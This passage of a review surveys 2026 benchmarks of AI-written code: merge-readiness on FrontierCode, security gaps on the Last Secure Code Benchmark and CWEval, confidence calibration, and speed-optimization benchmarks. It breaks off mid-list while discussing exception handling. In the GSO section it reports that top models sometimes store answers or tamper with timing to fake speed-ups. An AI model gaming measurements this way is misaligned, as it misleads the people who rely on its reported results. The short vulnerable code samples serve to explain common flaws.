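Lu and colleagues give an example from jsonschema, a C++ project, in which a blocker has no effect on what the program does. The task is to send every warning through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which adds a prefix and prints to the standard error stream. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote code of this form:

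```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other files may still refer to them.\n";
```

The user sees the right text, and a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later makes `LOG_WARNING()` write to a file, the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest will still go to the screen. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function, so Opus 4.8's version scores zero. This is a small piece of technical debt that hardly any test suite would detect.

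Each task's author checked the rubric for weaknesses by trying to pass it with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy programmer might. The author also wrote an unusual but valid solution to see whether the rubric would reject it. In Cognition's own analysis, the false positive rate was 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's.

### Scores from June to October 2026

FrontierCode has three nested subsets: Extended contains all 150 tasks, Main the 100 hardest and Diamond the 50 hardest. Cognition has revised the benchmark twice, so a score is hard to interpret without its version and subset. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 reports only Main and Extended and gives zero to runs that unfairly used the internet, for instance by consulting a source containing the solution. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a new set of tasks that require larger changes and have 43%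 more blockers.

| Version | Subset | Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Diamond | 8 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| 1.0 | Diamond | 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 29.3% |
| 1.0 | Main | 8 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| 1.0 | Extended | 8 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% |
| 1.1 | Main | 10 September | GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% |
| 1.1 | Main | 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
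| 2.0 | – | 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |

Opus 4.8 scored highest when the benchmark came out. The next day Scott Wu of Cognition announced that Claude Fable 5 had more than doubled Opus 4.8's Diamond score. The comparison is fair because the tasks and the version were the same. The rise on Main from 34.3% in June to 54.6% in October is harder to interpret because the version changed in between, but it is probably mostly real progress. Kimi K2.6, the best open-source model in June, scored 16% on Main in version 1.0, and its successor Kimi K3 scored 44.2% in version 1.1. That jump would be surprisingly large if only the grading had changed.

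The move to version 2.0 is easier to judge, because Cognition ran the same eight models on both versions. Opus 5.5 lost 9 points and GPT-6 Astra lost about 10, while the other six lost between 19 and 27. Kimi K3 fell to 17.7%. The gap between the best and worst of the eight grew from about 11 points on version 1.1 to 28 on version 2.0, which has larger changes and stricter standards. Claude Fable 5.2 came too late for this comparison, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November.

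Cognition has an interest in these results because it sells an agent and also trains models, which it scores on its own benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised its new model with a score of 50.0% on version 1.1 Main. In the October comparison, SWE-2 came third of eight on version 1.1 but sixth on 2.0, with 23.9%, a score Cognition published itself. Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, and SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by about 6 points on both versions. The benefit of the extra training therefore seems to have carried over to 2.0, although the fall in rank could suggest a model tuned to the older tasks.

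Outsiders can't inspect the tasks because Cognition keeps them private to keep them out of training data. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail that includes audit results, checks for leaked answers and the hidden requirements that the tests assume. A private benchmark can't easily meet that standard in full. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that publishes *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, does run its own version of FrontierCode 2.0, with 132 tasks and three attempts at each. This guards against companies misreporting their scores, but the firm still relies on Cognition's tasks and cheating-detection tools.

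Even Cognition doesn't choose models by their benchmark scores. Silas Alberti, one of FrontierCode's creators, says "we trust no eval" in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional customer story. His team has its most discerning engineers use each new model for a real day's work, then asks them whether they would keep the code.

### What a merge decision measures

Whether a maintainer would merge a change depends at least on whether it works, whether it follows the project's conventions, and whether the maintainer likes it. METR's reviewers recorded the main reason for each decision, so its results partly separate these factors. A FrontierCode score doesn't separate them, because a program that crashes and a program that splits a warning between two streams both get zero, although a user would notice only the crash.

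Some choices that look like matters of taste do have consequences later, as in the warning example. Version 2.0 also adds criteria for what Cognition calls thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. An agent that repaired the path flaw in the document importer but left the other three copies alone would fail that criterion. This is a correctness failure, but an ordinary test of the requested fix would not detect it.

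Other requirements are closer to local custom, and maintainers of a different project might reverse them. Even within one project, opinions differ from one review to the next, as the 68% shows. FrontierCode has no equivalent figure, since Lu and colleagues don't report how often human programmers, working from the same short instructions, would meet all the blockers at the first attempt. The standard may be stricter than the one the projects themselves apply, since in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0 the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. In one case, an agent auditing the tasks found a security vulnerability in the merged code. The 45.5% therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would reject more than half of an agent's everyday work, particularly as Cognition deliberately chose hard tasks.

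METR points out that open-source projects may change what they accept as agents write and review more of the code. Maintainers might stop caring about awkward code if agents do most of the later editing and can easily fix it, or they might become stricter if they have many pull requests to read. A maintainer who rejects working code for its quality is partly predicting that it will cause trouble later, and neither METR nor Cognition followed the changes long enough to find out how often that prediction is right.

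## Code that works as asked but can be attacked

A maintainer reading a pull request is more likely to miss a security flaw than an overlong function or a warning that prints in two places, because code like the document importer does everything the request mentioned. In a benchmark from October 2026, six leading models wrote working code for 74–91% of the tasks, but the best wrote code that both worked and withstood attack for only 25%. Every task comes from a place where real software once had a vulnerability, so the 25% is not an estimate for ordinary code.

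### Inputs nobody requests and policies nobody states

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, describe a task in which each model had to rewrite a service that attaches storage to a server by running the system's `mount` command. The original is in Java, but in Python the choice would look roughly like this:

```python
subprocess.run(f"mount {source} {target}", shell=True)   # one string
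subprocess.run(["mount", source, target])                # a list
```

Both lines work for an ordinary folder. But if someone saves the folder's name as `/data; echo hacked`, the shell in the first line treats the semicolon as the end of one command and runs the rest as another, so an attacker could replace `echo` with a harmful command. The second line passes the whole name to `mount` as a single argument, which would probably just produce an error message. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 built a string for the shell, and the other four models used a list. The code from all six passed the same 12 functional tests.

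A functional requirement links particular inputs to particular results, so a tester can check it with a sample of inputs. A security requirement is usually that *no* input may cause a certain result, not even one that an honest user would never send.

The semicolon is an attack in practically any program, but other flaws depend on a rule that can't be inferred from the code. Another task comes from LocalAI, a program for running AI models on one's own server. Users give it the address of a file to fetch, and an address beginning with `file://` makes the server read its own disk. The specification covered how to strip that prefix, follow links and read the file, but it didn't include the rule that the file must be inside the folder for models. All six models wrote code that would read any file on the machine, including `/etc/passwd`, which lists the user accounts. The real fix adds one check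 that the file is in the permitted folder.

How much the models are to blame for that vulnerability is debatable. An experienced programmer might restrict access by default, or ask which files a stranger may read. The agents couldn't ask because Wu and colleagues had switched off their interactive tools. But a user who doesn't think about security wouldn't have a good answer, and the code would still be vulnerable.

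### Scoring security and function together

A program that does nothing is hard to exploit. If you delete the importer's loop, no archive can overwrite anything, and the empty program would get full marks if only security were tested. Wu and colleagues found this problem when they tested their candidate tasks with an agent that changed nothing. The agent passed the security tests in eight of the 762 tasks, mostly because the service couldn't start, leaving nothing to attack. They withdrew those eight tasks.

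Separate scores for function and security don't show how many programs both work and are secure. Suppose 80% of a model's programs work and 60% are secure. The share that is both could be anywhere from 40%, if every broken program is secure, to 60%, if every secure program works. According to Dai, Xu and Tao (2026), most studies of methods for generating secure code measured the two separately and on different datasets, so the joint share can't be calculated.

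Researchers therefore run both kinds of test on the same program. Let *f* be the share of programs that pass the functional tests and *b* the share that pass both the functional and the security tests. Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, in *Smarter, but Not Safer*, use two measures:

$$\text{functionality-security gap} = f - b \qquad \text{conditional vulnerability rate} = \frac{f-b}{f}$$

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 90 work and 63 of those also withstand the attacks. The gap between the two rates is 27 percentage points, and the conditional vulnerability rate is 27/90, or 30%. A weaker model might write 50 working programs out of 100, 25 of them secure. Its gap is slightly smaller, at 25 points, but half of its working programs are vulnerable. The gap measures how often a request produces code that works but is vulnerable. The conditional rate is more useful to someone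 deciding whether to trust a program that already works.

### Rewriting code that once had a vulnerability

Wu and colleagues, from the National University of Singapore and Alibaba, started from 150 vulnerabilities in real projects. The public record of known flaws supplied 115, and security experts adapted the other 35 from Java code at their own companies. The team cut out the vulnerable code for each one at three scopes, which gave 450 tasks. They removed only the affected functions at the smallest scope (a median of 94 lines), whole files at the next (480 lines), and much or all of the project's source code at the largest (2,480 lines).

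The agent gets the remaining code, the build tools and a specification of what the missing part should do, with no mention of security. It has no internet access and can take up to 500 turns. Hidden functional tests then check the result, and hidden security tests attack the running program.

The team validated both sets of tests on a vulnerable and a repaired version of each project. The functional tests had to pass on both versions, and the security tests had to fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the repaired one. The security tests also had to fail on the vulnerable code with the lines of the repair pasted in as comments, which don't change how it runs. The team added this check because many of the older security tests it had started from only searched the source code for certain words.

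| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Conditional vulnerability rate | Secure at all three scopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72.4% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75.4% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 75.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 75.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82.0% | 2.0% |

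Kimi K3 wrote working code most often and secure code least often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed far more of the functional tests than the others, but when its code worked, it was about as likely to be secure as Qwen's or GLM's. The functional score is therefore a poor guide to how these six models rank on security. The last column shows the share of vulnerabilities that a model avoided at all three scopes. Even Claude Fable 5 avoided only 18 of the 150 at all three, which suggests that avoiding a flaw once is weak evidence that a model will avoid it again.

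Every model produced working code less often as the scope grew from functions to whole source trees. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 94.0% to 84.7%, and DeepSeek's from 84.0% to 61.3%. The security results were mixed. In Wu and colleagues' figures, the joint rate rose for three models, most of all for GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0% to 30.7%), and fell for the other three, most of all for DeepSeek (22.7% to 16.0%). They nevertheless describe it as flat or rising for every model.

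On the 52 vulnerabilities for which all six models produced working code at every scope, GPT-5.6 Sol's secure share still rose from 23.1% to 42.3%, so differences in which tasks it could finish don't fully explain the rise. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model filling a hole in existing code tends to recreate the original code, including its flaw, while a model that designs the whole module chooses its own checks. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

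Taking more turns didn't help much either. Claude Fable 5 used the fewest turns and had the most secure results, while Qwen, GLM and Kimi used about twice as many. (GPT-5.6 Sol ran in a different program that counts turns differently.) Within a single model, secure and vulnerable solutions mostly took about the same number of turns.

Kimi K3's attempt at a configuration importer shows that an agent can test its code carefully and still leave it open to attack. The importer had to read a ZIP archive of settings files in the YAML format. Kimi wrote its own checks, found that a corrupt archive would wrongly report success, fixed this, and ended with 33 passing checks. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but all four attacks on it succeeded. Kimi had used the YAML library's default parser, which creates any kind of object that the file names, including one that writes to the server's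 disk. All 33 checks used files that an honest user might upload. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe parser, which takes a few more characters to type.

The benchmark is also biased against models that have memorised flawed versions of well-known projects, a disadvantage they wouldn't have when writing something new. Wu and colleagues' experts read 120 failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. But people often want code that resembles existing open-source code, and a model may then repeat its old flaws.

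### Which weaknesses models avoid

Models avoid some types of weakness much more reliably than others. On the Last Secure Code Benchmark, the joint rate across all six models was 34.3% for memory errors, 24.3% for path and file flaws (the kind in the importer), 23.9% for injection and 18.3% for access control. It was only 2.4% for flaws that let an attacker trick a server into fetching something it shouldn't, as in the LocalAI case, and 0.7% (one success in 144 attempts) for flaws that reveal information to the wrong people.

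Wu and colleagues explain the order by whether the defence is an ordinary coding habit. A programmer who loops over a list normally checks whether it is empty, and in one task from an image library that check was the entire defence. Five of the six models included it, including Qwen3.8-Max, whose generated text never discussed the case of an empty list. Programmers have no similar habit for deciding which data a reply may contain, because that depends on who will use the program and what they are allowed to see. The explanation fits the highest and lowest categories well but fits injection less well, since models avoided injected system commands in 34.7% of attempts but injected program code in only 4.9%. The results for the two lowest categories are also based on just seven and eight vulnerabilities.

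A second study points to another influence, the tools available to the model. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) ran 32 models on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short tasks covering 31 types of weakness in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task has both functional and security tests (*CWEval*, 2025). The model completes a single function from its signature, a comment and a list of imports. Each model attempted each task 100 times, producing 380,800 programs in total.

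The same weakness had very different rates in different languages:

- When programs had to verify a signed login token, 73% of the working Go programs were vulnerable and only 4% of the Python ones. The flawed programs accepted any algorithm from a broad family. The Python library refuses to decode a token unless the programmer names an algorithm, so almost every Python program named one.
- With YAML files, 80% of the working Python programs were vulnerable and none of the JavaScript ones. The prompt for the Python task imported an unsafe loader, and most programs used it. The JavaScript loader is safe by default.
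- When unpacking archives, Python programs called `extractall` with its old, unsafe default. C and C++ programs copied an example in the prompt that had no path check. Go programs, which had neither, mostly wrote a check of their own.

Models seem to use the most direct method that the language or the prompt offers. If so, library developers can remove some of these flaws by making the safe call the default, without any change to the model.

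Almost no model avoids log injection. If a program records messages with the line `f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"` and `msg` contains a line break, the text after the break appears on a new line. An attacker can make that line look like a genuine entry, such as a successful login by an administrator. Removing line breaks from `msg` prevents this. Santos de Moura and colleagues found conditional vulnerability rates close to 100% for log injection in every model family they tested. The rates were nearly as uniform for HTTP response splitting, where the same omission lets an attacker add to a web server's reply. Both flaws are easy to fix, so lack of ability can't be the reason for them. Perhaps programmers rarely remove line breaks in ordinary code either, and the models learned from them.

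### Whether newer models are safer

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues examined programs generated by GitHub Copilot, an early autocomplete tool, and found about 40% of them vulnerable. This is the oldest well-known figure and people still quote it, but the system they tested is many generations behind current ones.

Santos de Moura and colleagues chose their 32 models to show change over time: three successive releases from each of seven families (Google, OpenAI, Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax), plus smaller, cheaper versions where these existed. In every family, the newest flagship wrote programs that were both working and secure more often than the first one did, but there was still a gap between how often its programs worked and how often they were also secure. With a single attempt per task, this gap ranged from 13 points (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro) among the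 newest flagships.

Google's models improved more than the gap alone suggests. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of working programs rose from 69% to 94%, while the gap fell by less than three points, a change too small to be statistically significant. But the same figures imply that the conditional vulnerability rate fell from about 44% to about 30%, so Gemini's working programs became noticeably safer. Because there were many more of them, a similar share of all requests still ended in working but vulnerable code.

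Progress wasn't steady either, and some weaknesses returned. OpenAI's gap fell from 30 points for GPT-4o to about 10 for GPT-5, then rose slightly for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses with the highest rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped writing programs that run a user's text as code, but the flaw returned in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

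One of these regressions clearly came from making a search feature more flexible. Older models wrote code that searched for the user's text literally, while the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that treated it as a regular expression, which describes a pattern to match. Some patterns take an extremely long time to match against certain texts, and the user supplied both the pattern and the text in this task, so an attacker could tie up the server.

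Smaller models were not always less secure than the flagship of the same generation. The difference was not significant in 13 of 22 comparisons. In eight of the other nine, the smaller model had the wider gap, while Gemini 3.7 Flash had a narrower gap than its flagship.

CWEval came out in January 2025, before most of the models, so some may have seen its tasks in training, which would exaggerate the improvement. It also has only one or two tasks for several weaknesses, so a "regression" can mean that a model changed its approach to a single exercise.

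Cannavale and colleagues used the same benchmark for 12 models from the GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama families and reached a gloomier conclusion, as their title suggests. With ten attempts per task, the last model in each family had a gap of 10 points (GPT-5.2), 17.7 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 25.2 points (Llama 4 Scout). Their own estimates show the gap narrowing by about 22 points for GPT and 13 for Claude from the first model to the last, which is too much to call marginal. They do call it marginal and put it at about five points, but that is roughly the change from the first model to the second in each of those families. "Not safer" is fair only for Llama, where they found no significant change.

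They also suspected, based only on Llama, that models with openly published weights were stagnating. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested five other open-weight families, and all five narrowed the gap significantly, either with one attempt per task or with fifty. Both studies found that log injection persists and that newer proprietary models got worse at avoiding one memory error in C, reading past the end of a block of memory.

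A third source, Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), shows hardly any progress. It gives an average security pass rate of 56% for eleven recent models, compared with 55% in its first edition. GPT-5.5 did best, with 68%. Veracode sells code scanning, and its press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), ends by recommending the company's own products. This commercial interest is a reason to examine the method closely, but not to dismiss the figures.

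Veracode gave each model 80 functions to complete, 20 for each of four weaknesses, and judged the results with its own static analyser. It checked that the code compiled but not that it worked, so its 56% average isn't the share of code that was both working and secure. Veracode did inspect a small sample by hand and found that code was very rarely secure just because it failed to do the task. Across all models, the pass rate was 87% for choosing sound cryptography and 83% for avoiding database injection, but 15% for cross-site scripting, where an attacker's text runs as code in another user's browser, and 12% for log injection. The average therefore depends heavily on which weaknesses are tested. It would have been about 85% with only the first two and about 14% with only the last two.

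Each model family could have improved even though the average stayed flat, because Veracode averages whichever models it tests for each edition, large and small. Last year's leader, GPT-5 mini, scored 72%, higher than any model in this year's list. Half the tasks also involve the two weaknesses on which models do worst. Veracode argues that a model completing a single function lacks the context to determine whether a value came from an untrusted user. If so, part of the low score is due to that missing context, and an agent with access to the whole repository might do better.

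Scanners also raise false alarms and miss real flaws. For *RealSec-bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set another analyser, CodeQL, to report anything suspicious. Of the 89 alerts they reviewed, only 44.9% were real vulnerabilities. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a case in which CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18% of Copilot's programs, while a manual inspection found it in 74%. Neither figure applies directly to Veracode, which deliberately chose weaknesses that its tool detects well. Attacking the running program avoids most false alarms, because the attack either works or fails, but it can find only the flaw it targets.

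### Confidence in insecure code

A vulnerable program would do less harm if the model also gave a low probability that its code was secure. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) tested whether models do this in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, using 36,000 programs from three models. After each program, they prompted the model for the probability that its code was secure, then ran functional tests and attacks on the code. They counted a case as "false trust" when the model gave at least 80% and the code was insecure or didn't work.

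All three models were overconfident. GPT-4o-mini wrote secure, working code in 12–15% of attempts, but its stated confidence was about 46 points too high on average. The rate of false trust was 34% for GPT-4o-mini, 17.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 38% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. A second analysis in the same paper gives lower rates of 9–17%, so the exact level is uncertain. On tasks in real repositories, the rates rose to 70–83%. Those tasks described a known vulnerability and told the model to repair it, which makes the misplaced confidence more worrying but also differs from ordinary programming. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are old models, and current ones may be less overconfident.

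Despite their overconfidence, models can identify vulnerabilities in code that they have just written, according to *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026). In the `mount` task, Claude Fable 5 noted unprompted that passing a list prevents injected commands. Models often seem to have the knowledge, but nothing in the request leads them to use it. On the Last Secure Code Benchmark, one added sentence about security raised GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate from 24.7% to 46.2%.

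In a 2022 experiment by Perry and colleagues, developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more confident that their code was secure. That assistant is long out of date, and today's tools might produce a different result. But unlike most later studies, the experiment included a group of people doing the same tasks without AI.

### What people would have written

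The size of the gap depends heavily on the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had a gap of 13 points on CWEval and 64 points on the Last Secure Code Benchmark. It ran as an agent only in the second, but an agent with hundreds of turns is unlikely to write worse code than the bare model, so most of the difference probably comes from the tasks.

Results on other benchmarks vary in the same way. *BaxBench* (2025) combines 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks into 392 tasks, each requiring a complete web backend. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that passed the benchmark's functional tests. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests from open-source projects. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57% of the requests and secure code for 11.8%, so about four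 in five of its working solutions were vulnerable.

SusVibes and the Last Secure Code Benchmark have the highest rates, and both consist of tasks where the original software turned out to be vulnerable. Wu and colleagues also ranked most of their candidate tasks by difficulty, favouring large repositories and fixes that changed many files and lines. This is a sensible way to build a hard benchmark, but the result can't be read as a general failure rate.

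Suppose programmers write 1,000 pieces of security-sensitive code and get 100 of them wrong. A benchmark collects those 100 tasks, and a model gets 75 of them wrong, for a score of 25%. The model's overall failure rate could still be much higher than the programmers' or the same. If the model also fails 75% of the other 900 tasks, its overall failure rate is 75%, compared with the programmers' 10%. But if the 100 tasks are unusually easy to get wrong, the model might fail only 25 of the others, and its overall failure rate would be 10%, the same as the programmers'.

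The original code can't serve as a comparison either. It fails the security tests for every vulnerability in the Last Secure Code Benchmark because the benchmark includes only code with a flaw. All six models do better than the original programmers on these tests, but that doesn't show that they write more secure code.

Few studies have given people and models the same instructions. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (2026) criticizes earlier work as not "species-fair". One large study compared over 500,000 samples of Python and Java, but its models worked from descriptions and function signatures that researchers had extracted from the finished human code. Another used the same prompts for people and models on 72 tasks, but one person wrote all the human solutions, and there is no way to tell how typical that person was. A study with more people would still need to choose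 its conditions carefully, because a company would often ask its programmers to review their code for security, while most benchmarks grade a model's first attempt without any such request.

Comparisons of generated and human code also conflict. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites recent studies as consistently finding more security problems in generated code than in human code. Cannavale and colleagues mention a study by Asare and colleagues in which Copilot didn't consistently repeat vulnerabilities that people had introduced, and sometimes suggested the fix.

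The attacks succeeded against programs that had passed their tests, so passing tests leaves security unchecked whether or not models write vulnerable code more often than programmers do. Whether AI makes software less secure than it would otherwise be depends on that comparison and on how much code people ship. A model with the same failure rate as a programmer will still add more vulnerabilities if it writes three times as much code and nobody reviews the extra.

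## Speed, resource use and failure handling in generated code

Tests usually run code on small inputs while the files and services it depends on are working. They rarely check what happens when an input is very large or when a file or service fails.

Suppose customers often upload the same document twice, and the importer needs a list of file names without repeats. A model might write:

```python
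def unique_names(names):
    result = []
    for name in names:
        if name not in result:
            result.append(name)
    return result
```

The line `if name not in result` compares the new name with the names already kept. If all *n* names differ, the function makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, so its running time is quadratic, growing roughly with the square of *n*. At an assumed 50 million comparisons a second, a test with 100 names makes 4,950 comparisons in about 0.1 milliseconds. A million names require about 500 billion comparisons, which take nearly three hours. The line `return list(dict.fromkeys(names))` produces the same list using a lookup table and should handle a million names in under a second.

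A test that checks the output can distinguish the two versions only if it also uses a large input and sets a time limit. With 1,000 names, the slow version takes about a hundredth of a second, so a company that never imports more than that has no reason to fix it.

### Comparing agents with an expert's change

The benchmarks *SWE-Perf* (2025), *GSO* (2025) and *SWE-fficiency* (2025) measure whether agents can make real code faster. Like SWE-bench, they start from open-source code as it was before a real change, but they use changes that made the code faster. Graders check that the agent's version still gives the right answers, then compare its speed with that of the developer's faster version.

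Speed-up is the old running time divided by the new one. Suppose an expert's change cuts an import from 60 seconds to 6 (a 10× speed-up), and an agent's change cuts it to 12 (5×). The agent's change fails on GSO, which requires an attempt to pass the correctness tests and reach at least 95% of the expert's speed-up. SWE-fficiency gives it a ratio of 5/10, or 0.5. OpenHands (2026), which makes the agent software used in these tests, says partial credit is useful because if any improvement counted as a pass, 1.1× would be worth as much as 10×.

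When GSO came out in May 2025, the best model solved under 5% of its 102 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to reach 25%, late that year, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page now lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1% and GPT-5.5 at 40.2%. Both models are several releases old, so these figures probably understate what current ones can do. But some of the speed-ups are fake. The prompt, reproduced on Epoch AI's *GSO* page, prohibits tuning the code to the inputs in the example script, but top models sometimes store answers for reuse or tamper with the timing. GSO also publishes a score adjusted for such tricks.

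SWE-fficiency scores look much worse, mostly because of how the benchmark averages them. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, list a score of 0.155 for Claude Opus 4.6, which sounds like about a sixth of an expert's speed-up. But Opus 4.6 beat the expert on 258 of the 498 tasks, and its median ratio was 1.006. The benchmark takes the harmonic mean of the ratios *r*:

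$$\text{score} = \frac{N}{1/r_1 + 1/r_2 + \dots + 1/r_N}$$

No ratio can be lower than 0.001. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and got 0.001 on the last would score 498 / (497 + 1,000), or 0.33. A failed patch counts as no change, so it gets a tiny ratio wherever the expert achieved a huge speed-up. For the eight agents that Chen and colleagues compared, the ten worst tasks carried 58.5–82.8% of the score's weight. *Merged, Not Measured* repeats the finding that agents reached less than 0.23 of the expert's speed-up. That figure is accurate as a score but describes a typical task poorly. LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page lists a later entry, MiniMax M3, at 0.348.

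Chen and colleagues also reran all 740 expert changes on four types of cloud machine. On SWE-Perf, only 48 of the 140 expert changes ran faster than the original code every time, and the median change in running time was 0.03%. Because the experts' improvements are so hard to detect, a low SWE-Perf score is weak evidence that an agent is bad at speeding up code.

GSO and SWE-fficiency did better, with 450 tasks between them passing the benchmarks' own validity rules on every machine. On 384 of these (85%), at least one of ten agents matched or beat the expert. That comparison favors the models because it takes the best of ten attempts after the fact. Still, Opus 4.6's median shows that by April 2026 a single agent roughly matched the experts on a typical SWE-fficiency task. Models did well on short exercises even earlier. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study by Coignion and colleagues in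 which the models' solutions ran faster than most human submissions to LeetCode, a practice site.

### Correct changes that save no time

These benchmarks make the job easier by giving the agent the slow script, whereas an engineer with a slow product usually has to find out which part is slow. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, tested whether agents could do this in seven applications made of many small services that communicate over a network. They created 65 tasks by adding known design faults, such as services that exchange far too many small messages, and scored the share of the lost speed that an agent recovered. The best of nine combinations of model and agent software averaged 42%, which is equivalent to reducing the average response time to 158 milliseconds after a fault had raised it from 100 to 200. Most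 failures were valid changes that didn't make the application measurably faster. The study covered only GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so it doesn't show how the leading American models would do.

Three other benchmarks separate correct changes from useful ones. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) uses 102 expert changes to three Python data libraries. *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks ranging from single functions to whole repositories, and half of the tasks involve rewriting the code in another language. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 complete programs, mostly scientific, with no expert change for comparison.

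| Benchmark | Agents | Correct | Correct and measurably faster | Experts measurably faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Opt | 3 | 88% | at most 16% | 93% |
| FrontierRefactor | 6 | 72% | 30% | 100% |
| Accelerate Bench | 16 | 92% | 68% | – |

Accelerate Bench's figure includes only speed-ups of at least 1.25×, while the other two include any speed-up above measurement noise. The experts also have an advantage on SWE-Opt, because the benchmark includes only changes that developers had already labelled as performance improvements.

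On FrontierRefactor, where the goal is to make programs faster, 19.3% of all attempts preserved the program's behaviour but made it slower. One rewritten C++ image parser ran about thirty times slower than the original. All of these changes would pass a test suite that checks only behaviour. The experts averaged a 1.84× speed-up, while the six agents averaged between 1.08× and 1.15×.

One reason is poor measurement. In a task to speed up a parser for YAML files, GPT-6 Astra timed its new code on 10,000 entries held in memory, and the time fell from 1.54 seconds to 15 milliseconds, about 100 times faster. On the benchmark's own workloads, where reading and writing data was the bottleneck, the speed-up was 1.146×, below the 1.157× needed to rule out noise. When Wang and colleagues gave the same model its measured speed-up after each round, it succeeded on 10 of 25 tasks by the third round,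 up from 4 in the first. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a similar result on 81 performance bugs in .NET software, where an agent's success rate rose from 3% to 20% once it had to benchmark its own fix.

Accelerate Bench gives agents eight hours and a test they can run repeatedly, which reports the running time in most tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged a 2.40× speed-up, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 3.83×, with at least 1.25× on every task. Timing feedback probably explains part of the difference from FrontierRefactor, but Accelerate Bench's programs may also have had more room for improvement, and FrontierRefactor counts only the workload with the smallest speed-up. Even with feedback, the right edits can be hard to find. In one program from Liu and colleagues, a change gave a 1.01× speed-up on its own and 6.4× after another change was in place.

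Memory use has been studied less than speed, and the results are worse. The experts in SWE-Opt reliably reduced peak memory on 70.6% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working as an agent, did so on 2.0%, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash on none. Sonnet 4.6's gains could still be large when it succeeded. In a single-attempt test, one of its changes cut peak memory about 16-fold and gave a speed-up that grew with the input to around 100×. A small test would have missed most of that speed-up, just as it misses how slowly `unique_names` runs on large inputs. All three models are old, and Sarıkayak and colleagues tested only Python.

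In real projects, agents and people seem to optimize code in similar ways. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) compares 1,130 performance pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people. Both groups used much the same techniques and reported checking their work at similar rates, though a reported check is weaker evidence than a measured speed-up. An earlier comparison, cited in *Merged, Not Measured*, found that agents reported checks much less often than people (45.7% against 63.6%), but it included only 83 human pull requests, and the newer study applies the same selection rules to both groups.

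All of this work covers cases where somebody wanted faster code, so it doesn't show how often an agent writes the slow version of `unique_names` when nobody has mentioned speed, which is the usual situation.

### How code hides a failure

Suppose the importer has to ask an accounts service how much storage a customer has paid for:

```python
def storage_limit(customer):
    try:
        reply = requests.get(f"{ACCOUNTS}/{customer}/limit")
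        return reply.json()["megabytes"]
    except Exception:
        return 500
```

When a step fails, Python raises an exception, an error signal that stops the program unless some other code catches it. Here the last two lines catch almost any exception and return 500 megabytes instead. The function has four weaknesses:

- It swallows the exception, which hides programming mistakes as well as network faults. If somebody misspells `"megabytes"`, the lookup fails for every customer and the importer carries on without an error message.
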